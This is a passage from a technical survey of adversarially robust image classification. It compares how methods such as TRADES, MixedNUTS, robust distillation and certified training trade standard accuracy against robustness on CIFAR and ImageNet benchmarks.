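The closest evidence comes from self-training experiments by Raghunathan and colleagues, in which 500,000 extra real photographs raised standard accuracy by 1.2 points for a normal network and 4.5 points for a robust one. A normal network has less to gain because it already classifies about 95% of test pictures correctly. If some generated pictures have wrong labels, it might gain even less from them, or lose accuracy.

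The WideResNet-94-16 is 2.3 points less accurate than a normally trained WideResNet-28-10, which reaches 96.0%. The gap would be 3.3 points if a normally trained network of the same size as the WideResNet-94-16 reached 97% with the generated images. Robust models from 2024 trained without additional images average about 86%, around ten points below the normal WideResNet-28-10. Generated images therefore probably remove most of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10, but not all of it.

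*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses diffusion models in another way, by training a classifier to make its internal features resemble those of a diffusion model, which are partly robust. This improved adversarial training on several datasets, in addition to the benefit from generated pictures.

### Whether attacked pictures still show their original class

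The predicted ceiling might exist because some attacked pictures no longer show their original class. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people later classified the unaltered versions.

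On average, the participants correctly labeled 64% of the attacked pictures, and their accuracy was about 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four participants gave its original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, most participants made the same mistake as the network, for example by seeing a dog where the original showed a horse. The others showed no clear object.

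This result weakens the assumption that a budget of 8/255 always preserves the true class. It is compatible with the large distances Yang and colleagues measured between classes, because an altered picture of a horse can look like a dog without matching any dog in the dataset. If the 727 judgments are correct, about 7% of the test pictures no longer show their original class after the attack, and a classifier shouldn't be expected to give the original label for them. Excluding those pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

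If people also classified the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the predicted ceiling of 89.8%, but that ceiling is for networks facing attacks designed against them, while the people saw attacks designed against a network. Attacks designed against people might lower their accuracy further. The study was also small, and CIFAR-10 pictures are so coarse that some are hard to recognise even without an attack.

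Invalid pictures directly limit robust accuracy, but they could also lower standard accuracy if they appear during training, because a network would learn, for example, to call something that looks like a dog a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues show one case in which a ten-step training attack made a horse look partly like a dog. They didn't measure how often this happens or how much it lowers accuracy.

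### TRADES and the weight on stable predictions

Adversarial training treats all errors under attack alike, whether or not the network would have been right without the attack. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated the two kinds of error:

$$\underbrace{\Pr[\text{wrong under attack}]}_{\text{robust error}}=\underbrace{\Pr[\text{wrong without attack}]}_{\text{natural error}}+\underbrace{\Pr[\text{right without attack, wrong under attack}]}_{\text{boundary error}}.$$

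The last term is called boundary error because it comes from inputs close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to push them across. The WideResNet-94-16 has a natural error of 6.32% and a boundary error of 19.97%, which add up to its robust error of 26.29%.

Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each kind of error:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,p_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

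The first term is the ordinary loss on unaltered pictures. In the second, p_θ(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are equal and grows as they differ more. The attack is the alteration that changes the network's probabilities most, and computing it does not require the label. The weight β sets how much stable predictions matter compared with correct ones.

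Suppose one network gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 90%, which falls to 60% under attack. A less confident network starts at 70% and also falls to 60%. Adversarial training gives both the same loss because it uses only the attacked prediction. With TRADES, either network can have the lower loss, depending on the weight of its robustness term.

| Network | Ordinary loss | Divergence | Total at β = 0.2 | Total at β = 6 |
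|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, falling to 60% | 0.105 | 0.226 | 0.151 | 1.463 |
| 70%, falling to 60% | 0.357 | 0.022 | 0.361 | 0.486 |

When the penalty has a small weight, the confident network has a lower total loss than the cautious one. A large weight reverses this order, although the cautious network is no better under attack. At an extreme weight, the penalty favours a network that ignores its input. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) notes that a classifier that always predicts the same class is perfectly consistent, however inaccurate it is.

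Hou and Liu trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with two weights. With a weight of 0.2, standard accuracy was 91.49%, but accuracy under a twenty-step PGD attack of 8/255 was 3.31%. With a weight of 2, the figures were 81.92% and 41.50%. Ordinary adversarial training did better than the second network on both measures, with 84.07% and 43.10%. Hou and Liu also cite Gowal and colleagues, who found that adversarial training can reach similar compromises by changing the training budget.

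TRADES therefore lets users adjust the compromise between accuracy and robustness, but it does not remove the loss of accuracy. It is still useful in other methods. For example, Bartoldson and colleagues used it with a weight of 5 to train their best network.

### Whether a robust network's predictions should stay constant

Robust training usually requires a network to give the same prediction for every perturbation of an input within the budget. Pang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that this is the wrong goal, because even a classifier that gave the true class probabilities for every possible picture would fail to meet it.

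Suppose that a blurred picture has a 60% chance of showing a cat, and that a small alteration lowers the true chance to 50%. A perfectly informed classifier would change its prediction from 60% to 50%. The usual robust error compares its prediction for the altered picture with the true probability for the original, so it counts the change as an error. Pang and colleagues compare the prediction with the true probability for the altered picture instead. If p is the true probability, q_θ the network's prediction and D a measure of the difference between them, the two definitions are

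$$R_{\text{usual}}=\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}D\big(p(x)\,\|\,q_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big],\qquad R_{\text{SCORE}}=\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}D\big(p(x+\delta)\,\|\,q_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

SCORE (self-consistent robust error) is zero for the perfectly informed classifier, so under this definition the most accurate classifier is also the most robust. Pang and colleagues consider the mismatch in the usual definition an essential reason for the loss of accuracy. On a small artificial problem, they found that training with SCORE kept the advantages of robust training and needed fewer examples.

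The argument matters only where the true probabilities change within the budget. If a picture clearly shows a cat before and after every permitted alteration, the two definitions agree. The human study suggests that the probabilities change for some CIFAR-10 pictures, but for most they probably don't. SCORE is also hard to apply exactly, because nobody knows the true probabilities for altered photographs and a dataset has only one label for each original. A new definition doesn't change how many ordinary pictures an existing network gets wrong, so it can reduce the measured loss only if it leads to a better training method.

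### Weaker attacks on some pictures or pixels

If some attacks damage accuracy without making the network more robust, training could weaken them. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with pictures near the decision boundary, defined as those that the network classifies correctly but that an attack with a budget of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size, can push into another class.

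One study trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and weakened the attacks on either the boundary pictures or the others. Reducing the attacks on boundary pictures from 8/255 to 0.8/255 or to zero barely changed robustness but did affect standard accuracy, which was better with the small attacks than with none. Weakening the attacks on the other pictures made the network much less robust.

Wang, Ye and colleagues conclude that full attacks on boundary pictures complicate the decision boundary without teaching the network anything useful. They attribute the loss of accuracy to a mismatch between changes in the picture and changes in the network's internal features. A simpler explanation for the lack of effect on robustness is that the network already fails on these pictures under very small attacks, so it may have little chance of learning to withstand large ones. The experiment supports using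 weaker attacks on boundary pictures, but it doesn't directly test the mismatch theory.

Their method adds a penalty to reduce the supposed mismatch. It starts with two versions of the same picture, ẋ and ẍ, made by random cropping and flipping. After attacking both, it blends the results ẋ′ and ẍ′ in random proportions λ and 1 − λ. The network's prediction for the blend should match the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked versions:

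$$p_\theta\big(\lambda\dot x'+(1-\lambda)\ddot x'\big)\approx\lambda\,p_\theta(\dot x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_\theta(\ddot x).$$

This encourages predictions to change gradually between the two versions. The table gives standard accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark and network | Adversarial training | TRADES, weight 6 | Robust Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
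| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 79.67% / 47.62% | 83.69% / 47.94% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% / 50.96% | 85.35% / 51.88% | 87.54% / 51.76% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% / 25.02% | 55.39% / 24.51% | 58.53% / 25.65% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.95% / 27.27% | 59.51% / 27.71% | 59.89% / 27.81% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32% / 17.07% | 46.75% / 16.60% | 46.77% / 17.88% |
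| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 47.79% / 20.00% | 51.14% / 20.02% | 49.32% / 21.30% |

Compared with adversarial training, Robust Alignment raises robust accuracy by 0.5 to 1.3 points in every row. Standard accuracy rises by up to 2 points, but hardly changes for the larger network on the CIFAR benchmarks. These gains are real because neither measure falls noticeably, but they are small compared with the loss in standard accuracy. The WideResNet's 87.54% on CIFAR-10 is still about eight points below what normal training achieves.

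Wang, Ye and colleagues also added their method to ReBAT, a stronger training method from 2023. On CIFAR-10, standard accuracy rose from 82.09% to 82.76% and robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. The trade-off remains, however. With the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, a version of Robust Alignment with a different loss function gained 0.3 points of robust accuracy over the basic version but lost 4.7 points of standard accuracy.

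Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, limit the training attack to part of each picture. A person or another network marks the pixels that matter most for recognising the object, and the attack leaves those pixels unchanged, so the network can learn fragile but useful patterns there. They report higher standard accuracy without a loss of robustness, and the largest gains against small attacks. During testing, however, AutoAttack can change every pixel, so the extra patterns remain open to attack, which would explain why the method helps most when attacks are small.

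### One network for many budgets

Hou and Liu's network takes the expected budget as an extra input and shares most of its weights across all budgets. A small second network, which adds only 4.6% more weights to a ResNet-18, uses that input to rescale and shift the main network's internal features. Training uses random budgets from zero to 8/255.

The table compares this network on CIFAR-10 with five ResNet-18 networks, each trained for one budget. Each column shows accuracy under attacks of a different size.

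| Network and attack | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks, PGD | 95.09% | 86.80% | 79.28% | 65.51% | 43.10% |
| Shared network, given the correct budget, PGD | 93.85% | 87.46% | 80.49% | 66.36% | 45.16% |
| Shared network, always set to 8/255, PGD | 87.44% | 83.73% | 79.58% | 69.80% | 45.16% |
| Separate networks, AutoAttack | 95.09% | 83.65% | 75.03% | 56.07% | 31.29% |
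| Shared network, given the correct budget, AutoAttack | 93.85% | 84.25% | 73.92% | 54.66% | 25.28% |

Only the row with a constant setting of 8/255 describes a single classifier that isn't given the strength of the attack. Its standard accuracy is 87.44%, which is 3.4 points higher than that of a separate network trained at 8/255 but 7.7 points lower than with normal training. It is also more robust to PGD than the separate network.

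The robustness result reverses under AutoAttack. At a budget of 8/255, the shared network's accuracy falls to 25.28%, six points below the separate network's. With a WideResNet-28-10, the difference is 13 points. Hou and Liu write that the shared network matches or surpasses the separate ones under every attack, but in their AutoAttack results it is less accurate at budgets of 2/255 and above.

The separate networks are also weak baselines. The one trained at 8/255 has 31.29% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while the adversarially trained ResNet-18 of Wang, Ye and colleagues has 46.74%. The shared network lets users choose between different compromises between accuracy and robustness, but it isn't evidence that one fixed classifier can avoid those compromises.

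### Mixing a standard and a robust network

MixedNUTS combines two already trained networks, a standard one with high accuracy and a robust one, without retraining either. *MixedNUTS* (2024) used popular standard models pretrained on large datasets and the best robust models on RobustBench at the time.

For each picture, both networks compute class probabilities, and the system takes a weighted average:

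$$p_{\text{mix}}(x)=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{std}}(x)+\alpha\,p_{\text{rob}}(x).$$

The robust network's weight, α, is at least one half, so it has at least as much influence as the standard network. Under attack, the standard network may assign probability 1 to a wrong class. The robust network still determines the combined prediction if the probability it gives its top class exceeds that of every other class by more than (1 − α)/α, which is about 67 percentage points when α = 0.6.

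Mixing a robust network with a standard one works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. When the robust network misclassifies an unaltered picture, its confidence is often low enough for the standard network to correct the error. When it classifies an attacked picture correctly, its confidence is often high enough to outweigh the standard network. No fixed weight could separate these two cases if the robust network were equally confident in both.

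MixedNUTS increases this difference by adjusting the robust network's scores before they become probabilities. It normalises and shifts the scores, raises their size to a power and rescales them. This increases high scores much more than low ones but barely changes their order, so it hardly affects the robust network's own accuracy. MixedNUTS chooses the power, shift, scale and weight α by searching over candidate values.

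In a simplified example with two classes, the adjustment cubes the difference between the two class scores and multiplies the result by 1.5. The weight α is 0.6, and the picture shows a cat in both cases.

| Picture | Standard network | Robust network, before / after adjustment | Mixture, before / after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | cat 100% | cat 45% / 50% | cat 67% / 70% |
| Attacked | cat 0% | cat 75% / 88% | cat 45% / 53% |

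Without the adjustment, the mixture misclassifies the attacked picture, although the robust network classifies it correctly. The adjustment makes the robust network confident enough in its correct answer to outweigh the standard network's wrong one. It also makes the robust network less confident in its mistake on the unaltered picture, so the standard network's correct answer outweighs it.

Across the three main benchmarks, *MixedNUTS* reports the following results. ImageNet has a budget of 4/255, and the other two have 8/255.

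| Benchmark | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 81.48% | 58.50% |

On CIFAR-100, the mixture's standard accuracy is about eight points higher than that of the best robust network of the time (75.22%), and its robust accuracy is less than one point lower. This is a much better compromise than TRADES achieves by changing its weight. Part of the gain comes from the large additional dataset that the standard network learned from, so a fair measure of the loss would compare the mixture with that network alone. The mixture also can't correct the robust network's confident errors.

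The system needs a lot of computation because both networks process every picture. The CIFAR-10 version has 499.5 million weights, compared with 267 million for a WideResNet-70-16, and uses about 151 billion arithmetic operations per picture. The earlier Adaptive Smoothing system, which included an additional network trained to choose the mixing weight, was slightly larger but needed only 117 billion operations. Its standard accuracy was almost the same, and its robust accuracy was about 1.7 points lower.

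Testing such a system by attacking only one of the networks could miss weaknesses in the combination. The score adjustment can also flatten gradients, which would make ordinary attacks less effective. The robust accuracies of MixedNUTS therefore come from a version of AutoAttack adapted to target the whole mixture.

Single networks have since caught up on the smaller benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, the vision transformer that Wu and colleagues trained in 2025 is more robust than MixedNUTS and more accurate on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-100, it is 2.3 points more robust but 0.6 points less accurate.

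## Distilling from robust and standard teachers

A mixture such as MixedNUTS runs two networks on every picture. Distillation needs the second network only during training, when a student network learns to copy a teacher's outputs. The student then runs alone. Robust self-training already uses a simple form of distillation, because its pseudo-labels come from a standard network. Experiments with other teachers show which properties a student can learn from its teacher, and whether it can become robust without losing accuracy.

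A student that beats an adversarially trained network of the same size has reached a better compromise between accuracy and robustness. But it shows that robustness doesn't lower accuracy only if it also matches the accuracy of a normally trained network of that size.

### What a student learns from unaltered pictures

Goldblum and colleagues began with ordinary distillation on CIFAR-10. Their students trained on unaltered images and learned only to match the teacher's soft labels. One student was a ResNet-18, like the teacher, and the other was a MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones that has about a fifth as many weights. The table gives standard accuracy, then accuracy under twenty steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255.

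| Teacher | Teacher's own accuracy | ResNet-18 student | MobileNetV2 student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 94.75% / 0.0% | 94.92% / 0.0% | 93.53% / 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 76.54% / 44.46% | 76.13% / 40.13% | 76.86% / 38.21% |

The robust teacher's students kept 90% and 86% of its robust accuracy, although they never trained on attacked pictures. They also inherited its low standard accuracy. The robust ResNet-18 student is almost 19 points less accurate on ordinary pictures than the standard teacher's student. Ordinary distillation therefore takes less computation than adversarial training (about 5 hours instead of 41 for a MobileNetV2), but it does not prevent the loss of standard accuracy.

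Robustness and accuracy were closely linked when Goldblum and colleagues added the true labels back to distillation. They trained MobileNetV2 students with the same robust teacher, giving the loss on the teacher's soft labels a weight of α and the ordinary loss on true labels a weight of 1 − α.

| Weight on the teacher, α | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 76.86% | 82.93% | 91.58% | 92.34% | 92.14% |
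| Robust accuracy | 38.21% | 28.36% | 9.65% | 7.96% | 2.73% |

With a weight of just 5% on the true labels, the student recovers most of the lost standard accuracy but loses three quarters of its robustness. This training does not penalise fragile patterns that predict the labels, so the student learns them as soon as they help.

Some robust teachers pass on little of their robustness. An adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10 had 84.41% standard and 45.75% robust accuracy, while its MobileNetV2 student had 92.49% standard and 5.46% robust accuracy. A likely reason is that large robust networks classify nearly all their training pictures correctly and confidently, so their soft labels are close to ordinary labels. A student that copies them is in effect trained normally. A WideResNet trained with TRADES passed on more robustness. Its student had 85.6% standard and 21.69% robust accuracy,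 compared with the teacher's 56.61% robust accuracy.

On CIFAR-100, ordinary distillation failed. The teacher had 59.90% standard accuracy and 28.36% robust accuracy, but the student had only 25.54% and 1.30%. Giving the true labels a weight of 5% raised the student's standard accuracy to 75.94% but lowered its robust accuracy to 0.02%.

### A dataset built from a robust network's features

Ilyas and colleagues transferred robustness through the pictures instead of the labels. Besides the relabelled pictures that contained only fragile patterns, they built a version of CIFAR-10 meant to contain only the patterns that a robust network uses.

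To replace a picture of a ship, for example, the researchers started from an unrelated training picture and changed its pixels step by step until the robust network's second-to-last layer responded to it almost as it did to the ship. They labelled the result "ship". The patterns that the robust network relies on now match the label. Other patterns come mostly from the starting picture, so they no longer help to predict the label.

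They then trained a new network on these pictures without attacks and tested it on the real test set. As a control, they built a second dataset the same way from a standard network's features. The budgets are measured in the ℓ2 norm.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust at 0.25 | Robust at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
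| Standard, pictures built from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, pictures built from the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The control shows that the robustness comes from the robust network's features, not from the rebuilding procedure. But the new network has less than a third of the robust network's accuracy at the larger budget, and it is almost ten points less accurate on ordinary pictures than a normally trained network. Rebuilding probably causes much of the loss on ordinary pictures, since the control lost nearly eight points there without gaining any robustness.

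### The loss in Adversarially Robust Distillation

Since ordinary distillation is unreliable, Goldblum and colleagues added attacks to it. Their method, Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\alpha\,t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S_\theta^t(x_i+\delta_i),\,T^t(x_i)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,L\big(S_\theta^t(x_i),\,y_i\big)\Big].$$

T^t(x) is the teacher's list of class probabilities for the unaltered picture, computed at temperature t. S^t(x + δ) is the student's list for the attacked picture. The alteration δ comes from ten steps of PGD against the student, which push its prediction away from the true label. KL is the same divergence as in TRADES. The first term trains the student to match, on the attacked picture, the teacher's probabilities for the unaltered one.

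The temperature t is 30 on CIFAR-10, which makes the probabilities almost even. For example, scores of 8, 4 and 0 become 38%, 33% and 29%. The student therefore has to match the teacher's scores for every class, not just the most likely one. Dividing the scores by t also shrinks the gradients, and the factor t² compensates for this.

The second term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. In most of the CIFAR-10 experiments, α is 1, which removes this term. The true label is then used only to construct the attack.

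Suppose the teacher gives an unaltered picture a 70% chance of showing a cat and a 30% chance of showing a dog. If the student gives the same probabilities under attack, the first term is zero. Adversarial training would still assign the student a loss of 0.36 and push its prediction towards 100% cat. TRADES compares the student's predictions for the attacked and unaltered pictures, so a network that ignores its input could avoid the penalty. Such a network could not avoid ARD's penalty, because the teacher's predictions differ from picture to picture.

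The next table shows MobileNetV2 networks on CIFAR-10, again tested with twenty steps of PGD.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation, standard ResNet-18 teacher | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| TRADES | 83.59% | 44.79% |
| ARD, TRADES WideResNet teacher, α = 1 | 82.63% | 50.42% |
| ARD, TRADES WideResNet teacher, α = 0.95 | 84.70% | 46.28% |
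| ARD, standard ResNet-18 teacher, α = 1 | 84.18% | 44.61% |

With the TRADES teacher, the student beats adversarial training on both measures when α = 1 and beats TRADES on both when α = 0.95. ARD clearly improves the trade-off, but its students are still 8.8 to 10.9 points less accurate than the non-robust MobileNetV2. Adversarial training loses 13.0 points by the same comparison, so ARD removes between a sixth and a third of the loss.

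A standard teacher produced a robust student under ARD but not under ordinary distillation, because ARD attacks the student during training, so robustness no longer has to come from the teacher. Compared with adversarial training, ARD with a standard teacher raised standard accuracy by 3.7 points and lowered robust accuracy by 2.3 points.

A student trained with ARD can also outperform its teacher. A ResNet-18 student of the adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 79.49% standard and 51.21% robust accuracy, compared with the teacher's 76.54% and 44.46%. However, that teacher's standard accuracy was unusually low. Hou and Liu's adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 84.07% standard and 43.10% robust accuracy under a similar attack. The student is much more robust than that network, but its standard accuracy is 4.6 points lower, and about 15 points lower than that of the normally trained ResNet-18.

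On CIFAR-100, ARD raised the robust accuracy of a MobileNetV2 from 22.80% to 27.64%, close to its teacher's 28.36%, while standard accuracy stayed at about 55.5%. The same architecture trained on unaltered images had no robustness but reached 76.38% standard accuracy, about 21 points higher.

### Standard teachers, robust teachers and teachers in between

Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022), in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, compared teachers systematically, using students with the same architecture as their teachers. Their method trains the student on attacked pictures x′ towards a blend of the teacher's answer and the true label:

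$$L\big(S(x'),\ \alpha\,T(x')+(1-\alpha)\,y\big).$$

Like the student, the teacher receives the attacked picture. Goldblum and colleagues found that doing this within ARD lowered both standard and robust accuracy, while Maroto and colleagues report slightly better results than with ARD. The true label in the blend may explain part of the difference, because it corrects the teacher's mistakes on attacked pictures. This correction matters most when the teacher is a standard model.

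The table gives standard accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, for ResNet-18 students.

| Teacher | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (adversarial training) | 84.22% / 46.99% | 56.91% / 19.67% |
| Standard | 86.28% / 44.63% | 62.09% / 19.56% |
| Adversarially trained at 2/255 | 86.59% / 45.42% | 62.09% / 22.12% |
| Adversarially trained at 8/255 | 82.70% / 47.66% | 56.87% / 24.61% |
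| Four standard teachers | 87.27% / 43.36% | 63.72% / 20.85% |
| Four teachers trained at 8/255 | 82.96% / 47.96% | 58.34% / 24.93% |

Standard teachers mainly raise standard accuracy, and teachers trained at the full perturbation budget mainly raise robust accuracy. The teacher trained at 2/255 raises both on CIFAR-100, where its student is 5.2 points more accurate and 2.5 points more robust than a network trained without a teacher. On CIFAR-10, its student beats the standard teacher's student on both measures but is 1.6 points less robust than the network trained without a teacher.

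Part of the contrast comes from tuning. Maroto and colleagues chose the blend α and the teacher's early-stopping point to maximise robust accuracy for robust teachers and standard accuracy for standard ones, so the teacher and the tuning goal changed together. Small differences are also uncertain, since a second comparison in the same paper gives the standard teacher's student on CIFAR-100 61.90% standard and 21.23% robust accuracy, the latter 1.7 points higher than in the table.

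No student comes close to the standard accuracy of a normally trained network. The most accurate student on CIFAR-10 has 87.27% standard accuracy, about 7.5 points below Goldblum and colleagues' standard ResNet-18, and it is less robust than the network trained without a teacher. A robust teacher of the same architecture raised the standard accuracy of a larger network, WideResNet-28, from 87.78% to 88.40% and its robust accuracy from 58.18% to 61.23%, but normally trained WideResNet-28-10 networks exceed 95% standard accuracy.

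*Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses a standard teacher to protect standard accuracy. It trains a standard and a robust network together. The standard network learns from unaltered pictures and their labels. The robust network receives attacked versions and is penalised when its class scores differ from the standard network's scores for the unaltered pictures. The idea is that the standard network finds a good boundary between the classes, and the robust network should reproduce it even under attack. The method is called learnable because the standard network keeps changing during this training.

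RobustBench lists two WideResNet-34-10 networks trained this way on CIFAR-100. The first, trained without the TRADES penalty, has 70.25% standard accuracy and 27.16% robust accuracy. The second, trained with a TRADES weight of 6, has 60.64% and 29.33%. The first network's robust accuracy is about two points lower, but its standard accuracy is almost ten points higher, a much better tradeoff than most methods offer. Its standard accuracy is still about 8 to 11 points below that of normally trained WideResNet-28-10 networks, which reach 78% to 81%.

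### Why a stronger teacher can produce a weaker student

Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, tested whether the most robust teacher is the best one for passing robustness to a student. They distilled 15 robust teachers from RobustBench into ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10, using six methods, including ARD. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher had 46.46% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The table shows seven of the teachers, and its last column gives the share of training images on which attacks transfer from student to teacher.

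| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Students' mean robust accuracy | Transferable attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 73.71% | 43.17% | 20% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 70.69% | 46.40% | 37% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (2023) | 67.73% | 48.10% | 54% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2021) | 64.20% | 50.20% | 68% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (2021) | 63.38% | 42.05% | 15% |
| WideResNet-34-10 (2021) | 56.94% | 51.87% | 98% |
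| ResNet-18 (2021) | 55.54% | 45.37% | 37% |

The most robust teacher produced students that were less robust than a network trained without a teacher. The best students came from a teacher whose robust accuracy was almost 17 points lower. The difference in size between teacher and student explains little here, although it was the explanation given in earlier work. Students of the two WideResNet-28-10 teachers differ by six points in robustness, and a ResNet-18 teacher did poorly although its students had the same architecture.

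Lee and Chung propose that attacks on the student need to affect the teacher as well. Let δ_S be the alteration that best fools the student and δ_T the one that best fools the teacher. They call a picture's attack transferable if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x)\big)\ \ge\ \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x+\delta_T)\big),$$

which means that the student's attack moves the teacher's prediction closer to the one it gives under its own worst attack than to the one it gives for the unaltered picture. Across all 15 teachers, the share of such pictures has a correlation of about 0.94 with the students' mean robust accuracy, calculated from the published results. The correlation with the teacher's own robust accuracy is about −0.33.

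When attacks generated against the student don't affect the teacher, the teacher still assigns nearly all the probability to the correct class, so its soft labels contain little more information than the true labels. Students of such teachers overfit. With the strongest teacher, a student's robust accuracy on test images fell 5.4 points from its peak by the end of training. Students of such teachers also gave less consistent answers under attack when they trained on different halves of the data. When Lee and Chung mixed true labels into the soft labels of a good teacher, this inconsistency grew steadily with the share of true labels.

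That last experiment is good evidence that excessive confidence does harm, but the evidence that transferability itself is the cause is weaker. Lee and Chung measured the shares with RSLAD, in which the student copies the teacher's answers to unaltered pictures only, so the teacher's reaction to attacked pictures can't affect the student directly. That reaction may simply indicate how confident the teacher is in general. The share also depends on the student, because it rose from 20% to 33% when Lee and Chung changed the student's training and kept the teacher. A more robust student may produce attacks that transfer better, in which case the share is partly a result of successful distillation. The best teacher fits the confidence explanation well, since it comes from a paper on low-temperature distillation and learned from soft labels.

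Their remedy weights each training image in proportion to how uncertain the teacher is about the attacked version. A variant adds ordinary distillation on unaltered images, mostly those where the teacher is confident. The table gives standard accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The students are ResNet-18 networks, or a closely related network on Tiny-ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
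|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.27% / 40.85% | 56.17% / 18.66% | 45.71% / 10.91% |
| TRADES | 82.70% / 46.46% | 53.37% / 22.32% | 42.06% / 13.33% |
| Weighted distillation | 84.27% / 50.34% | 59.11% / 27.58% | 57.16% / 23.42% |
| Weighted, with ordinary distillation added | 85.54% / 50.14% | 59.57% / 27.21% | 57.33% / 22.69% |

The CIFAR-10 teacher is the WideResNet-94-16. All the teachers gained accuracy from millions of generated images, so their students benefit from extra data that the models in the first two rows lack. This may explain some of the gain of more than 11 points in standard accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet. The weighted method also averages the student's weights over the last part of training. On CIFAR-10 with another teacher, when Lee and Chung added the same averaging to the other distillation methods, the weighted method's lead in robust accuracy over the best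 of them shrank from 5.6 to 2.2 points.

The compromise is better than that of adversarial training on all three benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, the best variant is still more than nine points less accurate than a normally trained ResNet-18, which reaches about 95%. Giving ordinary distillation more weight doesn't close the gap. With the 2021 WideResNet-28-10 as teacher, raising that weight from 0.2 to 0.5 increased standard accuracy from 86.39% to 88.19% but reduced robust accuracy from 49.72% to 40.78%. Goldblum and colleagues found the same tradeoff when they added true labels.

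### Students with provable guarantees

Passing AutoAttack doesn't prove that no better attack exists. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a model answers correctly under every permitted alteration of a given picture. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the verifier succeeds, so it can't exceed the true robust accuracy.

Verifiers usually fail to prove that adversarially trained networks are robust. Training can make such proofs possible by tracking intervals instead of single values. If an attack can move one input anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, then twice the first minus the second lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives guaranteed limits on the outputs. But the limits widen quickly, and a network that learns to keep them narrow loses a lot of standard accuracy. Current methods therefore train on a blend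 of the loss under an actual attack, which underestimates the worst-case loss, and the loss computed from the intervals, which overestimates it.

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, added distillation to this kind of training. A penalty pushes the student's second-to-last-layer features towards those of an adversarially trained teacher with the same architecture. It also uses intervals. If the teacher's value for a feature is 2 and the student's value can lie anywhere between 1.5 and 3, the penalty is the squared distance to the further end, which is 1. In practice, De Palma shrinks the interval towards the value under an actual attack, using the same blend as in the main loss.

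Each cell in the table shows accuracy without distillation, then with it. The ImageNet images are reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, and the figures are averages over six runs.

| Benchmark and budget | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% → 81.59% | 69.03% → 70.62% | 63.51% → 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% → 55.18% | 36.06% → 36.40% | 34.89% → 35.05% |
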